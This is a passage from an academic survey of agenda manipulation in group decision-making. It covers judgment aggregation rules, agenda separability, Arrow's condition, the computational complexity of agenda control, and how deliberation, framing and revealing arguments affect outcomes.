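The committee has three members and only four possible combinations, so it falls just short of this requirement. A translation-invariant rule could pick the one combination that no member holds, which would leave both institutions in Bonn. A third question would remove this exception.

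One rule that is immune to the choice of propositions adopts the most common complete view. It can't treat all members equally, because if everyone holds a different view, the rule has to favour a particular person. Cariani and colleagues also show that a translation-invariant rule, meaning one that doesn't depend on the language used, always gives somebody an opportunity to gain by voting dishonestly unless it has a dictator.

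These rules also ignore how similar voters' views are. If 40 of 100 voters agree on everything, and the other 60 reject their main claim but differ on details, the 40 can win.

### Separating unrelated questions

Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, propose a weaker requirement that many rules can meet. If an agenda divides into parts with no logical connection between them, the group's answers on each part should be the same as if it had considered that part alone. For example, if several people are labelling two photographs, one that may show Paris and one that may show Rome, whether they see the Colosseum in the second shouldn't affect the label on the first.

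A stricter version applies to parts of an agenda that are connected only through propositions they share. If the group would answer the shared propositions the same way when considering either part alone, then considering both parts together should not change any answer.

| The group | Passes for unrelated parts | Passes for overlapping parts |
|---|---|---|
| accepts propositions in order of support, skipping any that contradict earlier ones (ranked agenda) | yes | yes |
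| keeps a consistent set of majority judgments to which it can't add another (maximum Condorcet) | yes | yes |
| keeps as many majority judgments as it consistently can | yes | no |
| chooses the consistent answers that agree most often with the members' answers (median rule) | yes | no |
| changes as few individual answers as possible until the majority judgments are consistent | yes | no |
| minimizes its largest disagreement with any one member | no | no |

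Under the last rule in the table, adding an unrelated question can change the outcome of the court case. If the three judges used this rule on the original case, each judge's complete view would be equally acceptable. Suppose the chair adds an unrelated question, on which judges 1 and 3 say yes and judge 2 says no. The rule now produces a single result, which is yes on the new question and judge 2's view of the case, that there was no contract. In effect, the rule makes up for judge 2's loss on the new question by adopting judge 2's view of the case.

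The median rule fails the stricter test for a different reason. Suppose a majority accepts p, and accepts that p implies both q and r, but rejects q and r. The smallest change that restores consistency is to give up p, since keeping it would mean reversing the judgments on both q and r. The same is true of another accepted proposition, s, that also implies q and r. But when the group considers p and s together, rejecting both changes as many judgments as accepting q and r, so the result is a tie.

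Separability helps against a chair who adds irrelevant questions, and it stops members from influencing one part by voting dishonestly on another. It doesn't help the central bank's board, because its chair's propositions are connected to inflation. It also doesn't help with ranking three or more options, because Lang and colleagues show that such a ranking can't be divided into parts that meet either version of the requirement.

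### Arrow's condition as protection for the agenda

A ranking is a set of judgments such as "x is better than y". For rankings, independence becomes the economist Kenneth Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", under which the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. Arrow defended the condition mainly as a protection against agenda manipulation. Vannucci tests that defence with the model from the first section, in which members both propose options and rank them.

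Suppose three voters rank x-y-z, two rank y-z-x, and they use the Borda count. With all three options, y gets 12 points, x gets 11 and z gets 7. If the group settles the agenda first and leaves out z, x beats y by three votes to two. If the voters instead rank all the admissible options while proposing agendas, the group's ranking is y, x, z. Leaving out z then makes no difference, because y is still above x.

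Vannucci proves that when members submit both at once in this way, every method of combining rankings is immune to the choice of agenda, whether or not it satisfies Arrow's condition. When the agenda comes first, Arrow's condition is enough to guarantee immunity, but Vannucci shows that very little satisfies it once two minimal demands are added. For any two options, some set of individual rankings must lead the group to rank the first at least as high as the second, and no one person may have all the influence. The only method that meets these conditions always declares every option tied. If the group must also be able to reach every possible ranking, no method meets them all.

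Ranking everything at once allows much better methods. Some treat all members equally, respect unanimity and give members no reason to misreport their rankings, as long as members prefer group rankings closer to their own. But these methods sometimes produce a tie between two options even though everyone prefers the same one. Members also have to rank options that may never be on the agenda.

Somebody still has to decide which options are admissible, and Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure does this. In the example, a person with the power to declare z inadmissible before the vote could still make x win. Choosing premises in advance has the same weakness. Both methods protect the group from changes made after a certain point, so anyone who wants to manipulate the outcome has to act before then.

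### What a group might give up

A group can have focal agenda-insensitivity without a dictator if it gives up independence. For example, it could adopt all the answers of the member who disagrees least with the others, breaking ties by seniority. In the road ballot, no choice of questions could then get the repairs approved if every voter thought that at least one condition failed. But adding a question could change whose answers the group adopts, and so reverse its answer to an existing question on which members disagree.

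Cariani and colleagues discuss Nehring's argument that a group can be right to override implicit consensus when it votes on logically independent premises. The voters in the road ballot agree that some condition fails, but two-thirds of them think any given opponent is wrong about which one. Cariani and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that every decision has a suitable set of independent premises.

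A group can also drop the requirement to answer every question. If it accepts only what every member accepts, no choice of agenda can reverse its judgments, but it will decide very little. The relocation committee would conclude only that at least one institution should move. Cariani and colleagues prefer a less cautious version, in which the group adopts the most common complete view and leaves the matter open if there is a tie. This treats all members equally and doesn't depend on how anyone describes the decision, but the relocation committee would still be deadlocked because each member holds a different view.

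Fixed premises seem the most practical answer for a group that has to decide, provided that something other than the chair's preference determines them. A statute that defines liability as a valid contract plus a breach gives a court its premises before any judge sees the case. The committee on Bonn and Berlin has no such statute, so its chair can choose whichever row of the table they like, but only if they know all three members' views.

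## How much must a manipulator know and compute?

Like the chair of the relocation committee, the manipulators in most of the models so far need to know the members' views. These models assume that the manipulators have this knowledge and can work out how to use it.

### Issues with unknown scores

In the issue-list game, members know every score, so each names the issues that favour their own option. Suppose instead that Alan and Betty pool their lists under the sum rule, but don't know how the cars compare on resale value, which neither has listed yet. They will find out only after the lists are final. Until then, resale value is equally likely to raise or lower car 2's score by 2 relative to car 1's.

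If car 2 trails by 1, it is certain to lose unless Betty lists resale value as an issue. Listing it makes car 2 either win by 1 or lose by 3, which raises her chance of getting car 2 from 0 to one half. If car 2 leads by 1, listing resale value makes it either win by 3 or lose by 1. That would lower her chance from 1 to one half, so she should leave it off the agenda.

Adding the issue is a gamble that only the partner who is behind wants to take. That partner can add it alone under the pooled list, but under the shared list the partner who is ahead can keep it off.

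This changes if there is a second uncertain issue. Suppose car 2 trails by 1, Betty has listed resale value, and insurance costs are just as uncertain and unrelated to resale value. Alan now has a reason to list insurance costs even though his car was ahead, because car 2 would then win only if both issues favored it. Its chance would drop from one half to one quarter. If there were a third such issue, Betty would list it and bring the chance back to one half. When scores are uncertain, a member's best list can therefore depend on what the others list, even with only two options.

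### Voting on whether to take up an issue

Members may also be unsure which result they will want. Godefroy and Perez-Richet (2013), in *Choosing Choices*, study committees that first vote on whether to take up an issue. If at least a fixed number of members vote to do so, the committee then chooses between a proposal and the status quo. At the first vote, each member has only a private hint about whether they will like the proposal. They learn their own view before the second vote, and then vote honestly.

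Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices must agree to hear a case, although a majority decides it. When critics in the 1930s accused the Court of avoiding important cases, the justices defended the low quota by saying that they would rather err by taking a case than by rejecting one. Godefroy and Perez-Richet find that group members become choosier when the quota for taking up an issue rises, which suggests that justices would not offset a low quota by becoming choosier.

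A member's vote matters only when it is decisive. If the quota is four, a decisive voter knows that exactly three others voted to take up the issue. If the quota is nine, the decisive voter knows that all eight others did, so the proposal is more likely to pass, which helps a member who turns out to like it and hurts one who doesn't. As the quota rises, the chance that the proposal passes against the member's wishes grows proportionally faster than the chance that it passes with their support.

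Suppose a committee of three needs two votes to adopt a proposal, and each member gains 1 from it if they like it and loses 1 if they don't. Each colleague is either hopeful, with an 80% chance of liking the proposal, or doubtful, with a 20% chance. For now, assume that only hopeful colleagues vote to take it up.

| Votes needed to take up the issue | Colleagues, if the member's vote is decisive | Proposal passes if the member likes it | Proposal passes if the member dislikes it | Member votes to take it up if their chance of liking it is above |
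|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both doubtful | 36% | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | one hopeful, one doubtful | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | both hopeful | 96% | 64% | 40% |

A doubtful member therefore votes to take up the issue if one or two votes are enough, but not if the committee needs all three. Raising the quota helps someone keep issues off the agenda, because each issue then needs more votes and each member is less willing to vote for it.

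The quota for adopting the proposal has the reverse effect. If adoption required all three votes, every member could block the proposal later, so none would have a reason to keep it off the agenda. If one vote were enough to adopt it, the three thresholds in the table would rise to 26%, 46% and 49%.

These results depend on the second vote costing members little or nothing. In the example, a cost of 0.1 per member changes the thresholds to 35%, 26% and 46% for quotas of one, two and three, so raising the quota from one to two makes members less choosy. With a quota of one, a decisive member knows that both colleagues are doubtful, so the second vote would probably be a waste. The thresholds in the example rise with the quota only if the cost is below 0.04, and Godefroy and Perez-Richet prove that such a limit always exists. They also assume that one member's view of the proposal reveals nothing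 about another's, and they expect general conclusions to be hard to reach otherwise.

They also consider a single member who decides what the committee takes up. This agenda setter learns nothing from being decisive, so their threshold lies between those for a quota of one and for unanimity. In the example, it would be 25% if hopeful and doubtful members were equally common. When the second vote costs little, a committee with an agenda setter therefore takes up fewer issues than one where any member can raise an issue, but more than one that requires unanimity. Judged by the members' total benefit, the committee never takes up too few issues under a quota of one or too many under unanimity.

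### Voting dishonestly without knowing the other votes

Outcome-oriented members, who care only about the verdict, may not need to know how others will vote. In the tenure committee, such a member who opposes tenure can vote no on both teaching and research without risk. Information matters more if the member also cares about the findings.

Suppose member 3, who thinks the candidate is good only at research, loses 2 from a wrong verdict and 1 from each wrong finding. A false vote on research matters only if it defeats that premise. If it does and the committee accepts teaching, member 3 loses 1 from the wrong finding on research but avoids losing 2 from a wrong verdict. If the committee rejects teaching, it will deny tenure anyway, so member 3 just loses 1. Member 3 therefore gains by lying only if teaching is more likely than not to pass.

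A group can sometimes choose an agenda that makes such guesses irrelevant. For votes in which members don't know one another's preferences, *Content-based agendas and qualified majorities in sequential voting* recommends building the agenda "from the extremes to the middle", so that the more extreme options come up first and are harder to adopt. Sincere voting is then an equilibrium whatever members believe about the others, and under simple majority the Condorcet winner wins.

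On other agendas, a manipulator with incomplete information must decide how much certainty to require. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) defines three standards for a group of voters who know only part of the other voters' rankings. The weakest requires the group's false votes to elect their candidate for at least one way of filling in the missing parts, and the strongest requires this for every way. The middle standard requires it for every way that leaves the group able to elect the candidate. Finding suitable votes is often computationally hard even when very little information is missing.

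### What makes a problem hard

A chair with complete information can in principle try every possible agenda. Ten options have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check quickly, but twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. The question is then whether the chair can find the best agenda without checking every order.

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For many other problems, nobody knows such a method, but a proposed answer is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most theorists believe that no quick method exists for NP-hard problems. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose answers are easy to check.

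NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no method is quick for every possible group and agenda. A method may still be quick for nearly all the groups a manipulator meets, as with the bundling attacks that Alon and colleagues studied, and small cases are easy to solve.

### Choosing the options and their order

Computer scientists have studied the amendment and successive procedures mainly for sincere voters. Under the successive procedure, sincere voters accept the first option that a majority prefers to all the options still to come.

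In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017) give an example in which three voters rank three options a-b-c, b-a-c and c-a-b. Option a beats each of the others two to one, so it wins under the amendment procedure in any order. Under the successive procedure with the order a, b, c, only the first voter prefers a to both later options, so the group rejects a and then chooses b over c.

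Bredereck and colleagues show that a chair who knows every ranking can easily find out whether some order makes a given option win. For the successive procedure, the chair builds the agenda from the end, starting with the option that should win, here b. The chair can then put any option in front, as long as no majority prefers it to everything already placed. Option a can't go there yet because two voters prefer it to b, but c can. Now a can go first, since only one voter prefers it to both b and c. The order a, c, b therefore elects b. If the chair wants c, the method fails at the first step because a majority prefers each of the other options to c, so no order works.

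Under the amendment procedure, some voting order makes an option win if and only if a chain of majority victories leads from it to every other option. This condition is also easy to check.

In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced a different problem, in which a chair can add or remove a limited number of options or voters to make a chosen option win. In the example, a chair who wants b to win under the successive procedure can add c. With only a and b on the agenda, a wins two to one, but adding c draws the third voter away from a. Under the amendment procedure, adding c has no effect.

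The successive procedure also generally makes the chair's calculation harder. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) proves that choosing which options to add or remove is computationally easy under the amendment procedure and hard under the successive procedure. The amendment outcome depends only on contests between pairs of options. Under the successive procedure, the chair may need a set of new options that together draw away enough of a rival's supporters, and the effect of adding one depends on the others. Adding options remains a hard problem even if the original agenda has only two. Removing options becomes easier if few options come after the one the chair wants.

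Gaps in the chair's knowledge can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Pini, Rossi and colleagues note that preferences may be incomplete because people keep them private or because someone is still collecting them. The table combines the results of Bredereck and colleagues with those of Yang:

| What the chair wants to know | Amendment procedure | Successive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Can some order make x win? | easy | easy |
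| Can adding a limited number of options make x win? | easy | hard |
| Can removing a limited number of options make x win? | easy | hard |
| Could x win, if the chair knows only part of the rankings? | hard | hard |
| Is x certain to win, if the chair knows only part of the rankings? | hard | easy |

The last two problems are easy under both procedures when the number of options is small and fixed.

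### How often a suitable order exists

An easy calculation doesn't help if its answer is that no order works. Bredereck and colleagues tested this on 136 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, an online library of preference data. For each set, they calculated the share of the losing options that could win under a different order. On average, the shares were:

| | Amendment procedure | Successive procedure |
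|---|---|---|
| 108 sets with three or four options | 0% | 15.7% |
| 28 sets with more options | 3.4% | 9.9% |

The 0% means that each of the 108 smaller sets had an option that beat all the others. The rankings don't come from parliaments, and nobody chose the options strategically, as a chair might to create a cycle. But the results suggest that the main obstacle for a chair who can change only the order is often a lack of opportunity.

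False votes were also rarely enough to change the winner. Bredereck and colleagues calculated how many extra strategic voters would be needed to change the winner to any other option. With up to eight options, this took on average about 22% of the original number of voters under the amendment procedure and 26% under the successive procedure. With nine or more options, it took about 39% under both.

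### Choosing the order of issues, or which issues count

Groups also vote on separate issues one after another. Conitzer, Lang and Xia (2009), in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?*, imagine a community of 30 voters that may build a swimming pool, a tennis court, both or neither:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1–10 | only the pool | only the court | neither | both |
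| Voters 11–20 | only the court | only the pool | neither | both |
| Voters 21–30 | both | only the pool | only the court | neither |

Suppose people vote optimistically, hoping that the other vote will go their way. If the pool comes first, the first and third groups approve it. The first two groups then reject the court because they don't want both. If the court comes first, the community builds only the court. A chair who prefers one of these results can get it by choosing the order. Voting on both issues at once would take away this power, but optimistic voters would then approve both projects, the worst result for 20 of the 30.

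To predict the result of every order of the issues, the chair has to know how each voter would vote on each issue after every possible combination of earlier decisions. That is six answers per voter with two issues and 196,830 with ten, although a voter's answer usually depends on only a few other issues.

Even when the chair has all these answers, deciding whether some order gives the chair's preferred result is NP-complete. Conitzer and colleagues prove this for a chair who cares about a single issue and for one who cares about the whole outcome. The problem remains NP-complete with only one voter if that voter may be inconsistent, for example by supporting the pool whether the court has passed or failed but opposing it while the court is undecided.

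The chair's power disappears if everybody agrees to follow an order in which no voter's view of an issue depends on the outcome of a later one. Such an order often doesn't exist. When it does, a chair who insisted on a different order would probably arouse suspicion.

A manipulator may instead choose which issues count. In *Manipulating Elections by Selecting Issues* (2019), a party does this in a campaign, and each voter supports the candidate whose positions on the chosen issues are closest to their own. The party picks one list for everyone, whereas in the issue-list game each member contributes a list. *Election Control by Manipulating Issue Significance* (2020) extends this to changing how much each issue counts. The problem is easy if the number of issues is fixed, or if there are very few voters compared with issues. If a committee compares its options on ten issues, a manipulator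 choosing the list can try all 1,023 possible lists.

### Adding and removing propositions

In judgment aggregation, even checking whether a plan works can be hard. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure in Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2016) studies an outsider who adds or removes issues to make the group reach certain conclusions. The group uses the median rule from the previous section, also called the Kemeny rule. Working out the group's answers under this rule can be hard, and checking a single proposed agenda already requires solving an NP-complete problem. The outsider's problem is therefore in a class that theorists consider harder than NP-complete problems. De Haan proves the same for a member who votes dishonestly and for an outsider who bribes members.

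The group's result is easy to compute under premise-based voting because members only count the votes on each premise and draw the conclusions. But *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows that finding a helpful false vote is NP-complete if a member wants the group's answers to match as many of their own as possible. The difficulty comes from agendas with many connected conclusions, where a false vote on one premise can improve some results and worsen others.

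Under majority voting, the order of the propositions can change a decision only if the majority judgments are inconsistent. A group that wants to protect itself from manipulation might therefore check in advance whether a proposed agenda could ever produce such judgments, but this check is typically as hard as the outsider's problem under the Kemeny rule.

De Haan stresses that these are worst-case results and that manipulation may be easy in some restricted settings. The central bank's chair, with only three members and a few propositions to consider, can find the right agenda by hand.

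## Does discussion before a vote limit agenda manipulation?

Almost all the manipulators discussed so far have faced people whose views stay the same. Most groups talk before they vote, though, and some members change their minds. Political theorists disagree about whether this helps or hinders a manipulator. Riker thought that the outcome depends on who frames the choice, and a discussion gives everyone with an interest in the result a chance to frame it. Defenders of deliberative democracy reply that discussion can make people's preferences orderly enough to leave a manipulator little to exploit.

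### How a new issue can undo a majority

Riker identified three main forms of manipulation: strategic voting, agenda control and the introduction of new issues. A losing politician has most reason to introduce a new issue, because it can split the winning majority without changing anyone's mind on the original question.

Suppose a council has to choose one source of electricity, and its three members compare the options on cost and pollution:

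| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | coal | gas | wind |
| Omar | gas | wind | coal |
| Pia | wind | gas | coal |

Gas beats both coal and wind by two to one, so the order of votes makes no difference. The chair, who wants wind, mentions that the region's coal mine employs many people, while its gas comes from abroad. Pia now ranks coal above gas, as Nora already did, and Omar doesn't change his mind. Majorities then prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal, which is the three-voter cycle from the first section.

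The chair can now get wind by putting it last if the councillors vote sincerely, or by putting coal last if they vote strategically. The chair has told the truth and never argued for wind, and none of the three councillors has changed their first choice.

McKelvey's theorem suggests that openings for agenda manipulation are common once people care about two or more dimensions, and an open discussion lets anybody add a dimension. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) summarises the conclusion Riker drew in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982): democracy can't be relied on to find the common good, and its value may lie only in letting power change hands without violence.

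### Agreeing on what the choice is about

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that discussion can promote the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. People who have to justify their preferences in public tend to appeal to considerations that others share, so they may come to agree on what is at stake even if they still disagree about what to do.

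Single-peakedness is the property that matters. A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each member has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. When preferences are single-peaked, as in a vote on total spending alone, no option can beat the median member's favourite.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe three steps by which discussion could lead to single-peaked preferences, using energy as an example. The participants first settle on a common dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment. They then agree where the options lie on it, with coal at the cheap and dirty end, wind at the clean and expensive end, and gas in between. Finally, each picks a favourite and ranks the rest by distance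 from it.

If the council does this after the chair's remark, Pia moves gas back above coal, because she wants wind and gas is closer to wind than coal is. Gas again beats both rivals, whatever order the chair chooses. Omar, the median member, gets his first choice, and Nora and Pia each get their second.

Discussion can help limit agenda manipulation without making everyone agree. It helps even if only some members come to have single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options can be placed on one shared line and each member likes them less the further they lie to either side of a favourite. In a million randomly generated groups, List and colleagues found that the more members' preferences fitted on one line, the more likely it was that some option beat all the others in one-on-one votes. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, members also have no incentive to vote strategically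 when the group adopts the median member's favourite, as the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend in moderated small groups, question competing experts, and answer the original questions again. In the nine polls, between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, such as electricity policy in Texas and the future of the British monarchy.

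For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share who fitted it:

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share on one line before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% |

The largest rise, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The options ranged naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. In an experiment within that poll, half the participants discussed tax sharing before the local airport, and the other half discussed the airport first. In both groups, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came while they were discussing it, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

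Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell on average, so the participants weren't simply converging on one answer. Copying political leaders doesn't fully explain the change either. On the ten issues with usable knowledge tests, the share of participants whose rankings fit on one line rose by 14.7 percentage points among those who knew more at the end and by 5.2 points among the others.

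List and colleagues suggest that the high-attention issues showed no gain because people had already discussed them. The figures support this only weakly. All three issues had three options, so if nobody is indifferent, the preferences of at least two-thirds of any group will fit some ordering of the options along a line. When List and colleagues adjusted for this minimum, the high-attention issues started only slightly ahead of the low-attention ones. Riker had accepted that discussion might give voters a common dimension, but expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues answer that many important issues get little attention.

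The polls provide more evidence about the structure of preferences than about manipulation. On all 13 issues, at least one option beat or tied every other before the weekend began, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. A chair who controlled only the order of votes would have had little power over sincere voters before or after the weekend.

Discussion did, however, change which option won on eight of the 13 issues. In the Australian poll on the 1999 republic referendum, the majority's choice changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament, which 69 participants ranked first at the start and 209 at the end. The organisers had balanced the briefings and trained moderators not to push people towards any option. A committee chair who favours one option has no such duty, and these results show how much a change in the discussion could affect the vote.

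### What agreement on a dimension demands

Ottonelli and Porello accept that the three steps would produce single-peaked preferences, but argue that the steps require far more agreement than they seem to. The first step needs two opposed values, because people at both ends of a line have to defend their positions. If the only accepted value were productivity, nobody could argue publicly for the least productive option. A group might instead contrast productivity with fairness, but then its members have to believe that a more productive option is always less fair.

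The second step requires them to mean the same thing by those words and to expect the same effects from each policy. Many political disputes are about these meanings and effects. People who all favour gender equality disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it, partly because they have different ideas of equality.

The third step treats anyone who still doesn't fit on the line as irrational. The economist Jonathan Aldred objected that a person can accept a dimension and prefer both its ends to the middle, as somebody might like very short and very long hair but dislike medium length. Pia could be like this if she thinks that the council should at least save the miners' jobs if it won't pay for clean power. Ottonelli and Porello answer that such a person is really using a different dimension. But then pressing Pia to be consistent means pressing her to drop a consideration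 she cares about.

This criticism applies more to the explanation than to the poll results, which measure only the pattern of rankings. Participants' rankings can fit on one line even if their reasons differ, and participants can agree on a policy for opposite reasons. *What is Collective Deliberation?* (Xiromeriti, 2025) gives the example of a board that votes for higher wages, which one member supports because they expect higher productivity and another because they are a socialist.

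### Who picks the dimension?

A common dimension stops a chair from exploiting the order of votes, but somebody has to suggest it. Suppose the three councillors are in the cycle, with Pia ranking wind, coal, gas. They could escape it by agreeing on any of three trade-offs:

| Trade-off the council accepts | Order of the options | Who changes their second choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost against clean air | coal, gas, wind | Pia, from coal to gas | gas |
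| Local jobs against low subsidies | coal, wind, gas | Nora, from gas to wind | wind |
| Flexible supply against low running costs | gas, coal, wind | Omar, from wind to coal | coal |

Each trade-off removes the cycle and makes a different option win. The winner is always the middle option, because each councillor has a different favourite and the median councillor is the one who favours the middle option. A chair who wants wind to win can steer the discussion towards jobs and subsidies, and the order of the votes will then not affect the result.

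Steering a group in this way is harder than setting an order of votes, because the chair needs the others' acceptance and Nora can propose a trade-off that suits coal. The facts also limit the choice, since no one can honestly place wind between coal and gas on pollution. Still, a group that has agreed on a dimension has settled the most important part of its agenda, and the person who suggested the dimension may have chosen the result. In the Australian poll, the line that fitted most people had direct election in the middle before the weekend and parliamentary appointment in the middle afterwards. The winner changed in the same way, although so many first choices changed that the new line can't be the whole explanation.

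### When talking makes things worse

Discussion can also create a cycle. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after hearing one another. Discussion tended to bring the groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, a version of single-peakedness that allows several equally good best options. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to produce incoherent group preferences. Neither result depended on whether the members came to agree on a dimension.

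This can happen in the council. Suppose the members start with their original rankings and Nora argues for coal. If she converts Pia completely, coal beats both rivals. But if Pia gives more weight to her own opinion, she may accept only that coal is better than gas and keep wind first. This partial change produces the same cycle as the chair's remark about the mine.

It also hurts Nora, who would have done better to say nothing. Without the discussion, the council would have chosen gas, her second choice. Now the chair can get wind, which she likes least.

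Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023), in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, ask whether a better voting rule could prevent this. They set a modest condition that when some people bring others closer to their own views, the result shouldn't be worse for all of the persuaders than if nobody had talked. They prove that no rule can meet this condition along with two others: the group never chooses an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, and no single person can always get their first or second choice, whatever the others want.

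Any rule that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences also meets the condition on persuasion. The theorem therefore goes beyond the familiar problem of strategic voting, because it also excludes some rules that do give people a reason to misreport. Dropping either of the other two requirements makes suitable rules possible, but the group must then either accept options that everyone likes less than another option or give one member a privileged position.

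If all the councillors rank the options along the same line before and after the discussion, persuading a colleague can move the median only towards the persuader's favourite, and never past it. Nora's argument backfired because it took Pia off the line. Agreeing on a line therefore protects people from the chair's choice of order and also gives them a reason to speak openly.

*Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* (Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, 2024) reports simulations in which early speakers influence the outcome more than later ones, even when everyone is fully rational. So even if discussion stops a chair from gaining by ordering the votes, the chair may still gain by choosing who speaks first.

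### How a question can steer a discussion

Hoek and Bradley explain how somebody with no new information to offer can change another person's mind. In their example, Alice and Bob are deciding whether to go to a dinner party. Both know that Darian will be there, and that the evening will be a disaster if Gerry comes too, because Darian and Gerry are in a bitter dispute. Only Alice knows that Gerry is coming, but she hasn't put these facts together and expects to have fun. Bob asks what will happen if Gerry comes, and Alice sees at once that they should stay at home.

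In most formal models of belief, this is impossible, since people already believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Hoek and Bradley instead treat each belief as an answer to a particular question. Like the issue lists, a question is a partition, and it groups together the possible states of the world in which its answer is the same. Alice has answers to three questions: whether Darian will come, whether Gerry will, and what happens if both do. She has no answer to the larger question that combines these with whether the party will be fun. Once Bob raises that question, her answer has to fit the three she already has, and the only answer that does is that the party will be bad.

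The same process can mislead her. Suppose Alice also believes that another guest, Fiona, will bring a new puppy, and that a party with a puppy is fun. Her beliefs now imply both that the party will be fun and that it won't, but she hasn't noticed. She wants to stay at home if Bob asks about Gerry, but wants to go if he asks about the puppy. Suppose Bob knows this, and knows that she would rather stay at home if she considered everything. If he wants to go, he can mention the puppy but not Gerry.

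Alice draws the conclusion herself from things she already believes, so Bob doesn't need to lie and she doesn't need to trust him. A helpful question and a loaded one therefore work the same way. They differ in what Bob leaves out, which Alice can't tell from the question alone.

Hoek and Bradley use immigration as an example. Many voters may believe both that skilled workers help the economy and that a rising population crowds schools, without connecting either belief to immigration policy. Asking them whether immigrants bring skills moves them toward supporting immigration, while asking whether immigration increases the population moves them toward opposing it.

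The questions a group discusses also affect whether its members' preferences are single-peaked. In one version of the party example, Alice and Bob's preferences fit on a line if they discuss only the puppy, but may not if they also discuss Gerry. Leaving a question unasked can therefore help a group agree. Hoek and Bradley think political leadership partly involves directing attention to dimensions on which people can agree. The council's chair did this in the table of trade-offs.

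Their model offers some protection. If everyone's beliefs are consistent with everyone else's, and people ask every question and give every answer they can, they end up with the same beliefs whatever order they speak in. Staying silent about Gerry would then stop helping Bob as soon as somebody else mentioned Gerry. But people can't attend to everything at once, and when beliefs conflict, as Alice's do in the second example, the result can depend on which questions come up. Hoek and Bradley leave for future work a game in which people choose their questions to get the result they want.

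Limiting the discussion to one proposition at a time wouldn't solve the problem. *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments*, a 2007 paper by List, proves that under some plausible conditions nobody's opinion can change. List concludes that successful discussion has to be "holistic", meaning that people can't generally revise their judgment on a proposition by considering only judgments on that proposition. A useful discussion therefore has to give up the independence that protects a vote from added propositions, which leaves room for manipulation by whoever decides what the group discusses together.

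Some framing happens before discussion begins. Xiromeriti points out that members who share a plan to build a public gym will discuss where to put it and how to pay for it. Proposing a department store instead is out of order unless the members reconsider the plan itself.

### Showing and hiding arguments

Speakers can also choose which of their arguments to reveal. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) represents a debate as a set of arguments, some of which defeat others. In its murder case, the first argument is that the suspect should be presumed innocent. Evidence that the suspect was at the crime scene defeats it. Evidence that the suspect was at a party conflicts with the crime-scene evidence, so each defeats the other.

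Suppose a prosecutor holds the crime-scene evidence, a defence lawyer holds the party evidence, and the jury judges cautiously. The jury accepts an argument only after rejecting every argument that defeats it, rejects an argument only if an accepted one defeats it, and leaves the rest undecided.

| Evidence the lawyers reveal | Presumption of innocence |
|---|---|
| none | accepted |
| party only | accepted |
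| crime scene only | rejected |
| both | undecided |

Neither lawyer can lose by revealing their evidence, whatever the other does, and each sometimes gains, so revealing it is weakly dominant. Both lawyers therefore reveal their evidence. Similarly, every issue that separates the options reaches the pooled list when both sides have a supporter.

Competition between speakers exposes damaging information that their opponents know, but not information known only to the side it would hurt. Suppose only the defence lawyer knows that the suspect left the party early. Revealing this would defeat the party evidence, and the jury would then reject the presumption of innocence, so the lawyer does better to keep quiet. If the prosecutor also knew, the fact would come out anyway.

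The same argument may also help or hurt a speaker, depending on what others reveal. Suppose a party guest gives the suspect an alibi but also tells the police that the suspect had threatened the victim. The defence lawyer can prove that this guest is a liar. If the prosecutor relies only on the threat, the proof saves the suspect. If the prosecutor relies only on the crime-scene evidence, it destroys the suspect's alibi. The lawyer has to guess which evidence the prosecutor will use, just as members comparing three options have to guess which issues their colleagues will name.

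Group members may still disagree after sharing all their arguments. Awad and colleagues describe three detectives who know all the original arguments but reach different, equally reasonable conclusions. Two believe the crime-scene evidence and one believes the party evidence, so the group still has to vote.

A prosecutor who has never heard that the suspect left the party early can still ask when he left. The defence lawyer can't then hide this just by not mentioning it, and has to reveal it, refuse to answer or lie.

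## How well does agenda manipulation work with real people?

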